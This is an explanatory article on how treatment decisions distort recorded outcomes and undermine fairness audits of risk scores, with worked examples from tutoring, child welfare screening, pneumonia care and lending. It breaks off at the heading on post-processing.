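# Fairness corrections when treatment changes the outcome: how equalising groups on the recorded label can do harm, and what the counterfactual alternatives assume

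## Risk scores, treatment and the two meanings of "counterfactual"

A risk score is a model's estimate of how likely a person is to have a bad outcome, used to inform a decision about that person. Doctors use such scores to choose treatments, judges to decide whether to release a defendant before trial, and child welfare agencies to decide which families to investigate. For more than a decade, researchers in algorithmic fairness have developed tests of whether a score works equally well for different groups, such as races or sexes, and corrections for scores that fail them.

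The most widely used tests compare the score with recorded outcomes. This is a problem because people often make these decisions to change the outcome. When a pupil gets a tutor or a family is investigated, the record shows only what happened afterwards. The decision maker usually wants to know what would have happened without the tutor or the investigation.

### What a risk score is for

Child welfare hotlines are a good example of how risk scores are used. American agencies take more than 4.1 million calls a year about possible abuse or neglect, according to *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2020). For each call, a worker must decide whether to "screen in" the case, which means opening an investigation into the family. The worker makes this decision after seeing a risk score from a model trained on old calls.

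The mathematics behind the number is short. Write X for the facts on record about a person and Y for the recorded outcome, with 1 for the bad outcome and 0 for its absence. The ideal score is then

r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x),

the share of people with facts x who had the bad outcome. A threshold turns the score into a high-risk flag S, which is 1 for people above the threshold and 0 for everyone else. If a wrong flag costs as much as a missed case, the best threshold is one half. A higher cost for wrong flags pushes it up, and a higher cost for missed cases pushes it down.

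In their textbook chapter *Classification*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan set the problem up this way and point out a major assumption, which is that nothing anyone does based on X can influence Y. A rain forecast meets this condition because carrying an umbrella doesn't change the weather. The assumption fails for a dropout score, because a school that learns a student is likely to drop out may step in, and the student may then stay.

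Coston and colleagues point out that a model trained on the record estimates how likely a bad outcome was under past decisions, while the call worker needs to know how likely it is under the decision being considered now. The two probabilities are the same when past decisions had no effect on outcomes, but investigations, drugs and tutors are meant to affect them.

### Potential outcomes

Statisticians keep the two questions apart by giving each person two outcomes. The treatment, D, is any decision that may change the outcome, and it equals 1 if the person gets it and 0 if not. Y1 is the outcome the person would have with the treatment, and Y0 is the outcome without it. These are the person's potential outcomes, which many authors call counterfactual outcomes because at least one of them describes something that never happened.

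Hernán and Robins open their textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) with two heart patients. Zeus gets a transplant and dies five days later. He would have lived without it, so the transplant killed him. In their notation, Y1 = 1 (he dies with the transplant) and Y0 = 0 (he lives without it). Hera gets a transplant and lives, and she would have lived anyway, so both her outcomes are 0 and the transplant didn't affect her survival.

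They then tabulate the outcomes for a family of twenty. Six members die only if they get a transplant, six die only if they don't, four die either way and four live either way. Ten people die whether everyone gets a transplant or nobody does, so the average effect is zero, even though the transplant determines whether twelve of them live.

No real hospital could draw up that table. Each person either gets the treatment or doesn't, and the record shows only the outcome that goes with it:

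Y = D·Y1 + (1 − D)·Y0.

For someone who got the treatment, D is 1, so the second term is zero and the recorded outcome is Y1. For someone who didn't, D is 0 and the recorded outcome is Y0, so we never observe both outcomes for the same person.

The identity requires two assumptions, both of which *Causal Inference* spells out. The first is that one person's outcome doesn't depend on who else gets the treatment. This fails in a classroom if a tutored pupil passes the lessons on to a friend. The second is that everyone who is treated gets the same treatment. If some tutors are good and others are bad, "the outcome with a tutor" has no single value.

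For a risk score, the outcome that matters is usually Y0, the outcome without treatment. Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020) observe in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* that most settings have a natural baseline of doing nothing. Child welfare call workers, for example, have to screen in any child in apparent danger, whatever the odds that an investigation will help, so they need to know the risk without an investigation. An agency that wants to help the people who would respond best, rather than those at greatest risk, also needs to know Y1, the outcome with treatment.

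### Three ways for groups to match

Write A for the group a person belongs to. An auditor who compares groups often starts from two error rates. The false positive rate is the share of people with a flag among those who, on the record, escaped the bad outcome. The false negative rate is the share without a flag among those who suffered it. For group a,

FPR = P(S = 1 | Y = 0, A = a)

FNR = P(S = 0 | Y = 1, A = a).

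Papers differ on whether Y = 1 stands for the good or the bad outcome. In work on hiring and lending, it often stands for the good one, such as repaying a loan, which swaps the meanings of false positives and false negatives.

Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness criteria, which Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan reduce to three families. One of these, independence or equal flag rates, requires the score to flag the same share of every group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that a decision maker can satisfy this by choosing people carefully in one group and carelessly in another. Independence also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups' outcome rates differ.

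Their alternative, equalized odds, requires the false positive rate and the false negative rate to match across groups, which means S must be independent of A given Y. A perfect predictor always meets this requirement. Critics reply that when one group has the bad outcome more often, the most accurate score will generally have unequal error rates, so forcing the rates to match can leave some groups with a worse score than they could have had.

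The remaining family is sufficiency, which requires a score to mean the same thing in every group. Among people with the same score, the same share of each group must go on to have the bad outcome. Ordinary training often satisfies this, at least roughly, without any correction, provided the model can tell the groups apart.

If the groups differ in how often the bad outcome occurs, then except in degenerate cases no score can satisfy any two of these criteria at once, so somebody has to choose among them. Mishler and colleagues note that replacing recorded outcomes with the outcomes people would have had without treatment doesn't remove the conflict.

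All three criteria also depend only on how often each combination of A, S and Y occurs. When each variable takes two values, there are eight such frequencies, and none of them involves D. Two schools could therefore give an auditor identical figures even if one had no tutors and the other had tutors who rescued half the pupils at risk.

### Repairing a score that fails

Engineers can alter the training data, constrain the training, or adjust the finished score's outputs. Reweighing alters the training data. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) illustrates it with ten job applicants. Four of the five men and two of the five women were successful. If sex and success were unrelated, successful women would make up 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the applicants. They make up 20%, so each of them gets a weight of 0.30/0.20 = 1.5. The same division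 gives 0.67 for each unsuccessful woman, 0.75 for each successful man and 2 for the one unsuccessful man. After weighting, each sex counts as three successes and two failures, so the data contains no overall gap between the sexes for a model to reproduce.

Post-processing changes a model's flags without changing the model. In the version Hardt and colleagues introduced, the new flag depends only on the old flag and the person's group. The rule consists of four probabilities, one for each combination of group and old flag. An optimisation chooses the probabilities that equalise the error rates with the least loss of accuracy.

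The edits change flags at random, so they affect correct flags as well as wrong ones. Suppose a score flags 80% of the people in a group who have the bad outcome and wrongly flags 30% of the rest. Cancelling half of that group's flags at random lowers the false positive rate to 15%, but it also lowers the share of bad outcomes caught to 40%.

Post-processing is attractive in practice because anyone can apply it to a finished score without seeing how the score is computed, and private companies own many widely used scores. A common objection is that it openly sets different rules for different groups.

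Neither method, in its standard form, accounts for how the recorded outcome Y was produced. Reweighing equalises its rate across groups, and post-processing for equalized odds equalises the error rates measured against it.

### A perfect score that looks biased

Coston and colleagues use a classroom example to explain why that matters. Teachers have a score that predicts who will fail an exam and want to know whether it is fair enough to use for assigning tutors. Every student who gets a tutor passes, but the sessions clash with girls' sports practice, so only boys go.

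The original example has no figures, so the ones here are illustrative. There are 100 boys and 100 girls, and 40 in each group would fail without a tutor. Of those 40 boys, 20 get a tutor and pass. The score in this example does what the teachers need perfectly, flagging exactly the 80 pupils who would fail without a tutor.

| | Boys | Girls |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Would fail without a tutor (all flagged) | 40 | 40 |
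| Of these, got a tutor and passed | 20 | 0 |
| Fail on the record | 20 | 40 |
| Pass on the record | 80 | 60 |
| False positive rate on recorded outcomes | 20/80 = 25% | 0/60 = 0% |
| False negative rate on recorded outcomes | 0/20 = 0% | 0/40 = 0% |
| False positive rate on untreated outcomes | 0/60 = 0% | 0/60 = 0% |
| False negative rate on untreated outcomes | 0/40 = 0% | 0/40 = 0% |

An auditor who has only the gradebook finds a false positive rate of 25% for boys and zero for girls. The score made no errors, because the 20 boys counted as false positives would have failed without a tutor. But the gradebook doesn't show this, so the auditor would naturally conclude that the score is unfair to boys, or at least that it assigns tutors to boys who don't need them.

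Judged by the recorded outcomes, the flags also violate equal meaning of a score, because only 20 of the 40 flagged boys fail, compared with all 40 flagged girls. They meet only the criterion of equal flag rates, at 40% for each group. Judged by the untreated outcomes, the same flags meet all three criteria.

This can happen even when boys and girls have equal access to the tutor. In the classroom next door, tutoring is at lunch, so both can attend, and the teachers assign places at random, but the tutor is effective only with boys. If half the pupils at risk in each group get a place, 20 boys pass who would have failed, and no girl does. The gradebook then shows the same 25% and zero. An auditor who checks only that boys and girls had the same chance of a tutor will miss the problem, because the difference comes from whom the tutoring helped.

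### Two questions with one name

A tutored boy's untreated outcome is a counterfactual because it is what would have happened to him, just as he is, without the tutor. Fairness researchers also use the word for what would have happened to a person who had belonged to another group. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a decision as fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group.

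In the classroom audit, the treatment D varies and the exam result is the outcome. Kusner and colleagues instead vary the group A, along with any facts about the person that group membership has affected, and their outcome is the decision.

The two meanings can also lead to opposite decisions about the same pupil. Coston and colleagues imagine a girl who is at high risk of failing because her parents or earlier teachers gave her less support than they would have given a boy. She will probably fail without a tutor, which is a reason to give her one. If she had been a boy all along, she might have been in no danger of failing, and a school that based its decision on that counterfactual might leave her without help.

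"Counterfactual fairness" is the established name for the group question, but Coston and colleagues also use it as the heading for their discussion of treatment. The clearer name for the treatment version of equal error rates is "counterfactual equalized odds". It replaces Y with Y0 in the definition of equalized odds, so the flag S must be independent of A given the untreated outcome.

No gradebook contains Y0 for the pupils who had a tutor. A tutored boy who passed has the same record whether he passed because of the tutor or would have passed anyway. When treatment has changed the recorded outcomes, on which outcomes should groups match, and what must we assume to measure whether they do?

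## Finding out whether treatment has shaped the recorded outcomes

Before choosing which outcomes to compare, an auditor needs to know whether anyone's decisions changed them. The usual audit figures can't show this because they leave out the treatment, and a larger dataset of the same kind won't help. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can predict its own data well and still be systematically wrong about the wider population, and that some of these errors are undetectable without knowing how the data came to be distorted. An audit therefore has to start by asking the people who run the service what happens to someone between the score and the outcome.

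### What to ask about the label

A little algebra shows what to look for. The recorded and untreated outcomes can differ only for people who got the treatment, so Y0 − Y = D·(Y0 − Y1). The average over group a is

P(Y0 = 1 | A = a) − P(Y = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = a) × E[Y0 − Y1 | D = 1, A = a].

The left side is how much the record understates the group's risk without treatment. The right side is the share of the group that was treated, multiplied by the average benefit to those treated. In the classroom where only boys could attend tutoring, 20% of the boys had a tutor, and all of them would otherwise have failed. The record therefore understates the boys' risk by 20 percentage points but does not understate the girls' risk. In the classroom next door, the girls also had tutors but did not benefit, so the record was off by the same amounts.

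If the product is equal for two groups, the difference between their recorded outcome rates is correct. Their recorded error rates can still be wrong, because those also depend on whether the score flagged the people who benefited from treatment.

An auditor can turn this into four questions:

1. Which decisions could have changed the outcome between the day of the score and the day someone recorded the result?
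2. Did some groups get these treatments more often than others?
3. Did some groups benefit more from them?
4. Under which decision does the user of the score need to know the risk? This is the baseline.

The list of decisions should include the terms set alongside the main decision. A bank that approves a loan also sets the amount, the duration and the interest rate. A court that releases a defendant may set a bail amount and other conditions, and an employer that hires someone sets the hours and pay. Majumdar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-Binary Treatment Discrimination* that many fairness studies treat such terms as facts about the applicant, although the decision maker controls them.

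Once staff can see the score, it belongs on the list too. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, argue that introducing a score amounts to a change of policy, because it alters what staff do. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (2026) adds that a score can also affect how faithfully an institution follows its own procedures. A possible example is BEACON, a hospital model whose predictions include respiratory failure. In *A global log for medical AI* (2025), researchers found that patients had tests in 74% of the four-hour periods after an alarm, compared with 60% of randomly chosen periods. They caution that this doesn't prove the alarms caused the extra tests, since doctors may have noticed the same deterioration themselves. They could make this comparison only because the hospital kept a log of predictions and what followed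 them.

Ordinary records are enough to compare how often groups got a treatment. Comparing how much they benefited is harder, because it requires knowing what would have happened to treated people without the treatment. A randomised trial solves this problem. Chance decides who gets the treatment, so the control group is representative of everyone in the study, as *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) explains. Without a trial, the auditor has to rely on assumptions to estimate the benefits.

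### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known example of a label shaped by treatment comes from a large American project of the mid-1990s, described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). The project's researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. On one dataset, neural networks reached an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical model. AUROC, also called AUC, is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.

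A less accurate system that produced readable rules learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. The pattern was in the data because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate that much. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent such patients home without that care.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same thing. They knew ways to correct the asthma problem, but they couldn't see what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have looked safe because doctors treated them aggressively. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, whose weights they could read and change.

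Caruana and colleagues later trained a new kind of model on 14,199 of the patients, about 11% of whom had died. The model shows the effect of each fact in a separate graph. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care, but hadn't confirmed it.

When a factor that should raise risk appears to lower it, an auditor has good reason to look for a treatment that explains the reversal. Finding no reversal is weak evidence that treatment hasn't affected the outcomes. If intensive care had only halved the extra risk from asthma, the graph would still have shown a higher risk for patients with asthma, and nobody would have noticed the treatment's effect.

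Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the asthma graph or redrawing it by hand so that asthma raises the risk. This prevents the most dangerous mistake, but the new number comes from expert judgement. If hospitals sent almost no asthma patients home, the data contain little evidence of what would have happened to them there. Intensive care also doesn't explain the whole pattern. Caruana (2017) mentions that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner, an advantage they might keep even if a hospital sent them home.

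Whether the original model needs repair depends on who is using it. In a later talk, Caruana (2022) called it correct for a health insurer but not for treatment decisions. The insurer wants to know how many patients will die given the care they usually get, while the admitting doctor needs to know what would happen to this patient at home. Patients at home still got antibiotics and instructions to call if they didn't improve, so the doctor's baseline isn't quite "no treatment".

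### Changed, missing and mismeasured outcomes

Labels can be wrong in other ways that an auditor might confuse with this one. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) distinguish these problems using an imaginary bank that trains a model to predict who will repay a loan.

The bank knows whether past borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it refused would have, which researchers call the problem of selective labels. The bank also uses an older model to set interest rates. Higher rates make repayment harder, so even a complete repayment record would partly reflect the bank's own pricing. If the older model's rates were higher for one group, that group would default more often. The new model would then rate that group's members as riskier, and the bank would appear to have good grounds for refusing them.

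A proxy label is an outcome that measures the wrong thing. Fawkes and colleagues give the example of an employer who wants to find good workers but trains a model on performance reviews. If managers underrate some groups, the label is biased, even if no treatment affected anyone's work.

All of these problems can occur in the same service, and child welfare is a good example.

| Problem | What is in the record | Child welfare example |
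| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Treatment changed the outcome | An outcome for everyone, including people whose treatment altered it | An investigation may prevent another call about the family |
| Selective labels | No outcome for some people | Only investigated families have a record of whether a child went into care |
| Proxy labels | An outcome for everyone, but not the one that matters | Another call may not be about serious abuse |

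A proxy label requires a better measurement, which adjusting for treatment cannot provide. The other two problems are more alike than they seem, because treated people's untreated outcomes are also missing. A refused loan applicant has no recorded outcome, but a tutored pupil has an exam result that an analyst can easily mistake for the result the pupil would have had without tutoring.

Fawkes and colleagues also checked how common these problems are in the benchmark datasets used to test fairness methods. Among datasets with a real decision behind them, they report that 85% had outcomes that the decision maker's other policies could have influenced, 85% had selection problems and 69% had proxy labels, and that every one had at least one of the three. They say there were 14 such datasets, but their appendix lists only 12 and marks 11 of those as affected by the decision maker's other policies.

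These are judgements about how each dataset came about, not measurements of an effect. In the credit datasets, the lender sets a credit limit, which affects the chance of default. In the student datasets, the university's policies affect who succeeds. The exception was a bank's telephone marketing campaign, where the recorded outcome was what the bank wanted to increase. The 85% is therefore a reason to ask about treatment in almost any audit, but it doesn't measure how often the answer would change the audit's result.

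### Two models of risk in Allegheny County

Coston and colleagues measured the difference using over 30,000 calls to the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The data included more than 1,000 facts about each call, such as the type of allegation and the family's criminal justice and behavioural health records. The outcome was re-referral, meaning another call to the hotline within six months.

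The researchers trained two random forests on different sets of calls. They trained the standard model on all calls and their recorded outcomes. They trained the model of untreated risk only on calls that workers had screened out, because the recorded outcomes of those calls show what happened without an investigation. They then applied the second model to every call. This works only under exchangeability, the assumption that among calls with the same recorded facts, the worker's decision was unrelated to what would have happened without an investigation. The researchers consider this reasonable because the data include most of what the workers see, but nobody can test it with these data.

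The two models can rank families in opposite orders, as in this invented example. Suppose 60% of one type of family would have another call if nobody investigated. Workers investigate 80% of these families, and an investigation cuts the figure to 10%. The recorded rate is then 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%. For a second type of family, the risk is 30% without an investigation and 5% with one, and workers investigate 10% of them. Their recorded rate is 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 5% = 27.5%. A standard model would rank the second type as riskier, although the first is twice as likely to have another call without an investigation.

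In the real data, whether the standard model or the model of untreated risk did better depended on the method of evaluation. The standard model did better when judged by recorded outcomes, and the two did equally well on screened-out calls alone. When Coston and colleagues used doubly robust evaluation, which estimates the untreated outcome for the whole population of calls, the model of untreated risk did better.

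They had already tried the same comparison on 100,000 simulated people, for whom they knew both potential outcomes. The simulated treatment cut risk by 90% in both groups, but reached 71% of one group and 40% of the other. Again, the standard model looked better than the alternative when judged on recorded outcomes, but it was worse when judged on the true untreated outcomes.

The choice of outcome mattered even more for comparisons by race. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the families it rates at 30% go on to have another call. On the recorded outcomes, the model of untreated risk looked unequally calibrated for Black and white families, because workers investigated Black families more often and the investigations reduced later calls. An auditor with only these outcomes would have rejected the model as unfair. On the estimated untreated outcomes, however, it was well calibrated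 for both groups, while the standard model underestimated the risk for both.

Doubly robust evaluation relies on exchangeability, as the training did, so Coston and colleagues looked for other evidence. Social workers decide first whether to investigate a family, then whether to offer services, and finally whether to place a child outside the home. If they judge danger reasonably well, risk should rise from each stage to the next. Scores from the model of untreated risk rose in this way, but the standard model's scores put more high-risk cases among the screened-out families than in any other group.

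The researchers also tested how well each model's scores predicted placement outside the home, which neither model had been trained to predict. The standard model had an AUROC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, and the model of untreated risk had 0.62. Workers at the time screened in about half of all calls. If they had screened in the half with the highest scores from the standard model, they would have screened out nearly half of the cases that ended in placement. With the model of untreated risk, they would have screened out 27%.

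Officials decide on placement, so a model that repeats their mistakes will do well on these checks. An AUROC of 0.62 is also modest. But the standard model failed as we'd expect if investigations and services had worked, by giving low scores to the families they had helped.

### What the county uses now

The county's call workers use the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which is separate from these research models and which Allegheny County's Department of Human Services (DHS) has used since August 2016. According to Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018), the original version estimated the risk of placement within two years if workers screened in the call. According to Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), that version also had a re-referral model, which predicted whether a child whose call had been screened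 out would be the subject of another call within two years, so the tool already included an estimate of risk without an investigation.

The county later dropped the re-referral score because, according to Allegheny County DHS (2024), a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. The tool now predicts only whether a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years. The county's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes this more loosely as the likelihood that the child will experience harm.

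The new label, removal from the home, is closer than a repeat call to the harm the county wants to prevent. But as Coston and colleagues note, the data show removals only for investigated families, so the label can't be used to estimate the risk a family would face if it weren't investigated.

The tool has also changed who gets investigated. When a family scores 18 to 20 out of 20 and has a child under 16, the software selects an investigation by default. When the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven, the default is no investigation. Supervisors regularly override both defaults. Before the tool, workers screened in Black children at higher rates than white children, especially in higher-risk cases, and the gap has since narrowed. An analyst who pools calls from before and after 2016 therefore mixes two treatment policies that affected the groups differently.

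### Predictions that make themselves come true

Once a score starts to influence treatment, its accuracy becomes hard to interpret. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe two opposite cases. A hospital may respond to a high predicted risk of readmission with extra follow-up, which keeps the patient well and makes the prediction look wrong. Doctors may respond to a high predicted risk of death by withdrawing life-saving treatment, so that the patient dies and the prediction looks right.

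In the second case, ordinary monitoring can make harm look like success. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023; published in *Patterns* in 2025) gives an example about radiotherapy for people with terminal cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, a medical centre reserves it for the patients with the best chance of living another six months. Its model predicts survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer receive the treatment. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre is withholding it from the patients it would help.

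The original example has no figures. The ones below are illustrative and assume 100 patients of each type.

| | Everyone gets radiotherapy | Only patients with slow-growing tumours get it |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Fast-growing tumour, alive at six months | 40 | 20 |
| Slow-growing tumour, alive at six months | 60 | 60 |
| AUROC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more people die, but the model appears to perform better because the two types of patient are now easier to tell apart. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if some group's outcomes get worse. They prove that a model can be both, even in a simple setting with one yes-or-no fact about each patient. In simulations with ordinary treatment effects, the AUROC of harmful models sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

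Whether a rising AUROC is good or bad depends on what doctors did before. If they treated nobody and now treat high-risk patients, a successful treatment brings those patients' outcomes closer to those of low-risk patients, so the AUROC falls. If they treated everybody and now treat only patients with good prospects, a rising AUROC means that they have harmed the others. These results assume that the earlier policy was to treat everyone or no one, but practice in most hospitals is less uniform.

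Checking calibration after deployment can also reveal whether outcomes have changed. In the table, a model trained on the old data would predict 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% of them now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a model which stays well calibrated after deployment can't have changed any outcomes, and they conclude that it was useless for making decisions. Poor calibration after deployment shows that something has changed, but the auditor must still find out whether patients are better or worse off. Existing safeguards don't require this. According to *From algorithms to action*, neither the guidelines for validating prediction models nor the checklist of the American Joint Committee on Cancer protects patients from models that are accurate but harmful in use.

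The harm can also become permanent. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that denies ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients with less than a 10% predicted chance of survival. People with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant fall below that threshold. Without ECMO more of them die, which seems to justify the rule. If ECMO improves, the hospital won't find out that it could now save these patients.

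A doctor deciding whether ECMO would be futile needs to know the patient's chance of surviving with it, so the relevant baseline is the outcome under treatment, Y1. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. That helps as long as some similar patients still get the treatment, because otherwise there are no new outcomes to learn from.

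### Loan terms and other treatments that aren't yes-or-no

Banks can create the same loop. Fybish and Susnjak describe an applicant who gets a high interest rate because a model predicts default, and then defaults because of the high rate. But an interest rate has no obvious "untreated" value, because every loan has some rate, amount and duration. Each combination has its own potential outcome.

Majumdar and colleagues developed a method for this situation that estimates what terms a person would have received as a member of the other sex, and then whether those terms would have changed the outcome. In data on New York mortgages from 2017, they estimate that women would typically have had loans about $29,000 larger if lenders had treated them as men. About $7,000 of this came directly from sex, and the rest came through differences between men and women in characteristics such as income.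 The larger loans would have made little difference to whether lender and applicant reached an agreement.

German loan data are more directly relevant to risk scores because they include repayment. Women in the data got slightly smaller and shorter loans than men. Majumdar and colleagues estimate that if men had received women's terms, 8% of the loans men defaulted on would have been repaid, while 1% of the loans they repaid would have ended in default. Men's larger loans therefore made them look like worse risks than they would have been on women's terms.

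Loan terms have already affected the repayment record used to train the model, so leaving them out of the model doesn't solve the problem. Majumdar and colleagues instead estimate each applicant's chance of default under many terms and average the results, using the same range of terms for everyone. They propose the range that the better-treated group received. This range serves as a baseline, and a bank that chose a different range would get different scores.

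The estimates also assume that the data contain everything that influenced both the terms and repayment. This is a strong assumption for loan data. Applicants usually request a particular amount, so some of the difference in loan size may reflect what men and women asked for rather than how lenders treated them. A bank can test the estimates because, unlike an outside auditor, it sets the loan terms. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that it could offer the new terms to a small group of borrowers and see whether they repay as predicted.

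## What standard fairness corrections then do to each group

An auditor who finds unequal error rates can usually correct them only against the recorded outcomes, since no one can observe the outcomes people would have had under different treatment. If treatment changed the recorded outcomes, the correction can leave a group with less help than before. Which group loses help depends on who got the treatment, how well it worked and what the score was trained to predict.

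### A school district with equal recorded error rates

Mishler and colleagues show this with a school district that wants a score for assigning tutors. The minority makes up 30% of the pupils. Without tutors, 40% of minority pupils and 20% of majority pupils would fail.

Before it has a score, the district already provides tutors to 60% of the minority pupils who need one and 40% of the majority pupils who need one. Among pupils who would pass without a tutor, 30% of the minority and 20% of the majority also get one. Tutoring never causes anyone to fail. The model's only free parameter is the strength of tutoring, which is the share of pupils in need who would pass with a tutor. It is the same for both groups.

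The district's new score satisfies equalized odds on recorded results. In each group it flags 80% of the pupils who failed and 10% of those who passed, so the false negative rate is 0.2 and the false positive rate is 0.1. But the district needs to know what share of the pupils who would fail without a tutor get a flag.

Take the pupils in one group who would fail without a tutor. Call the share of them who had one t, and the strength of tutoring m. Then t × m of these pupils passed because of a tutor, and the score flags 10% of them. The rest failed, and the score flags 80% of those. Altogether,

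P(S = 1 | Y0 = 1, A = a) = 0.8 × (1 − t·m) + 0.1 × t·m = 0.8 − 0.7·t·m.

If tutoring has no effect, m is 0 and the score finds 80% of the pupils in need in both groups. If tutoring has a strength of 0.8, the score finds 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 46% of them in the minority and 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 58% in the majority. The gap between the groups is always 0.14 times the strength, so more effective tutoring widens it.

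The groups' need rates don't appear in the formula. The minority falls behind because more of its pupils in need already had tutors, and those who passed because of the tutoring were recorded as passes. Pupils who would pass without a tutor all pass on the record too, and the score treats them equally, flagging 10% of them in each group.

A more accurate score doesn't solve the problem. A score that predicted recorded results perfectly would flag every pupil who failed and nobody who passed. At a strength of 0.8, it would flag 52% of minority pupils in need and 68% of majority pupils in need, a gap of 16 percentage points instead of 11.

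### What happens if the district follows the score

Now suppose the district tutors exactly the pupils the score flags. The table shows the model's results for 1,000 pupils, with a tutoring strength of 0.8.

| | Minority | Majority |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| All pupils | 300 | 700 |
| Pupils who would fail without a tutor | 120 | 140 |
| Pupils in need with a tutor, before the score | 72 | 56 |
| Pupils in need with a tutor, following the score | 56 | 81 |
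| Other pupils with a tutor, before the score | 54 | 112 |
| Other pupils with a tutor, following the score | 18 | 56 |

Sixteen fewer minority pupils in need get a tutor, while 25 more majority pupils in need get one. The minority does worse than before when 0.8 − 0.42m is below 0.6, which happens when the strength m exceeds about 0.48 (Mishler and colleagues give 0.5). The majority gains at every strength, because the score always identifies at least 52% of its pupils in need and only 40% had tutors before.

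Part of the minority's loss arises because fewer pupils are tutored overall. The district used to tutor 294 pupils, and the score flags only 210. A district that kept all its tutors could give the other 84 places to unflagged pupils, which might make up the loss. But the flags would still be biased, because the score would still flag a smaller share of the minority pupils who need tutoring.

The score is also worst at finding the pupils whom tutoring would help. Suppose that, among pupils of the same group with the same recorded result, being flagged is unrelated to how they would do with or without a tutor. Minority pupils whom no tutor can rescue always fail, so the score flags 80% of them. Those whom a tutor would rescue often had one and passed, so it flags only 38% of them. If the district follows the score, the number of pupils rescued by tutoring falls from 58 to 36 in the minority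 group and rises from 45 to 58 in the majority group. Failures across the district rise from 158 to 165, even though slightly more pupils in need have a tutor.

### How much rests on the assumptions

The formula uses two independence assumptions. The first, which Mishler and colleagues state, is that the flag is unrelated to Y0 among pupils in the same group with the same recorded result. A pupil who passed because of a tutor must be as likely to be flagged as one in the same group who would have passed anyway. Mishler and colleagues say this would hold if, for example, the score predicted recorded results very well.

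In a real school, this assumption may well fail. Pupils whom a tutor rescued probably resemble those who failed, with similar absences and earlier marks, so a score based on such facts would flag more than 10% of them. But the score can flag only 10% of all minority pupils who passed, which limits how many of the rescued pupils it can flag. Without the assumption, at a strength of 0.8, the same error rates allow the score to find 42% to 61% of the minority pupils in need and 54% to 86% of the majority pupils in need. At best, then, the minority ends up about where it started, at 60%, and equalized odds does not determine which group the score serves better.

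The second assumption is that, among pupils in need, those who had a tutor were as likely to benefit from tutoring as those who didn't. If teachers were good at picking pupils whom tutoring would help, more of the need disappeared from the record, and the score detects even less of it.

Tutoring falls below its old level only if the district also follows the score, and people who use scores often have wide discretion. Mishler and colleagues cite evidence that judges have little faith in predictions of reoffending and that scores can have little effect on decisions. A teacher who knows that a pupil passed only because of a tutor can still arrange tutoring when the score doesn't flag that pupil.

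### Reweighing simulated data

The tutoring model starts with a score that already has equal error rates. Coston and colleagues instead applied two standard corrections to a simulated population and measured the effects. In that population, 71% of one group and 40% of the other received treatment. About 40% of each group would have the bad outcome without treatment, so the two groups are equally in need of it. In both groups, people at higher risk are more likely to receive it.

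The simulation's formulas imply that about 11% of the more-treated group and 22% of the less-treated group have a recorded bad outcome. Coston and colleagues found that reweighing equalised these recorded rates, but the rates that would occur if nobody were treated, which had been equal, no longer were. The weights imply that these untreated rates become about 43% in the more-treated group and 36% in the less-treated group.

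This result concerns the training data, so it doesn't show that anyone gets a worse score. Consider two people, one from each group, who each have a 50% risk without treatment. Under the simulation's formulas, a model trained on recorded outcomes would predict a risk of about 13% for the person from the more-treated group and 28% for the other. After reweighing, the figures are about 18% and 21%, so reweighing brings that model's scores for two people with the same need closer together. The weights do harm if engineers use them to train a model of untreated risk, because they create a difference between the groups where there was none.

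Reweighing helps the first kind of model here only because the two groups are equally in need. In the school district, 21% of minority pupils are recorded as failing, compared with 14% of other pupils, and the true difference in need is larger, at 40% compared with 20%. Reweighing would set both recorded rates to about 16%, which would remove the last sign in the data that minority pupils need more help.

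### Post-processing a good score

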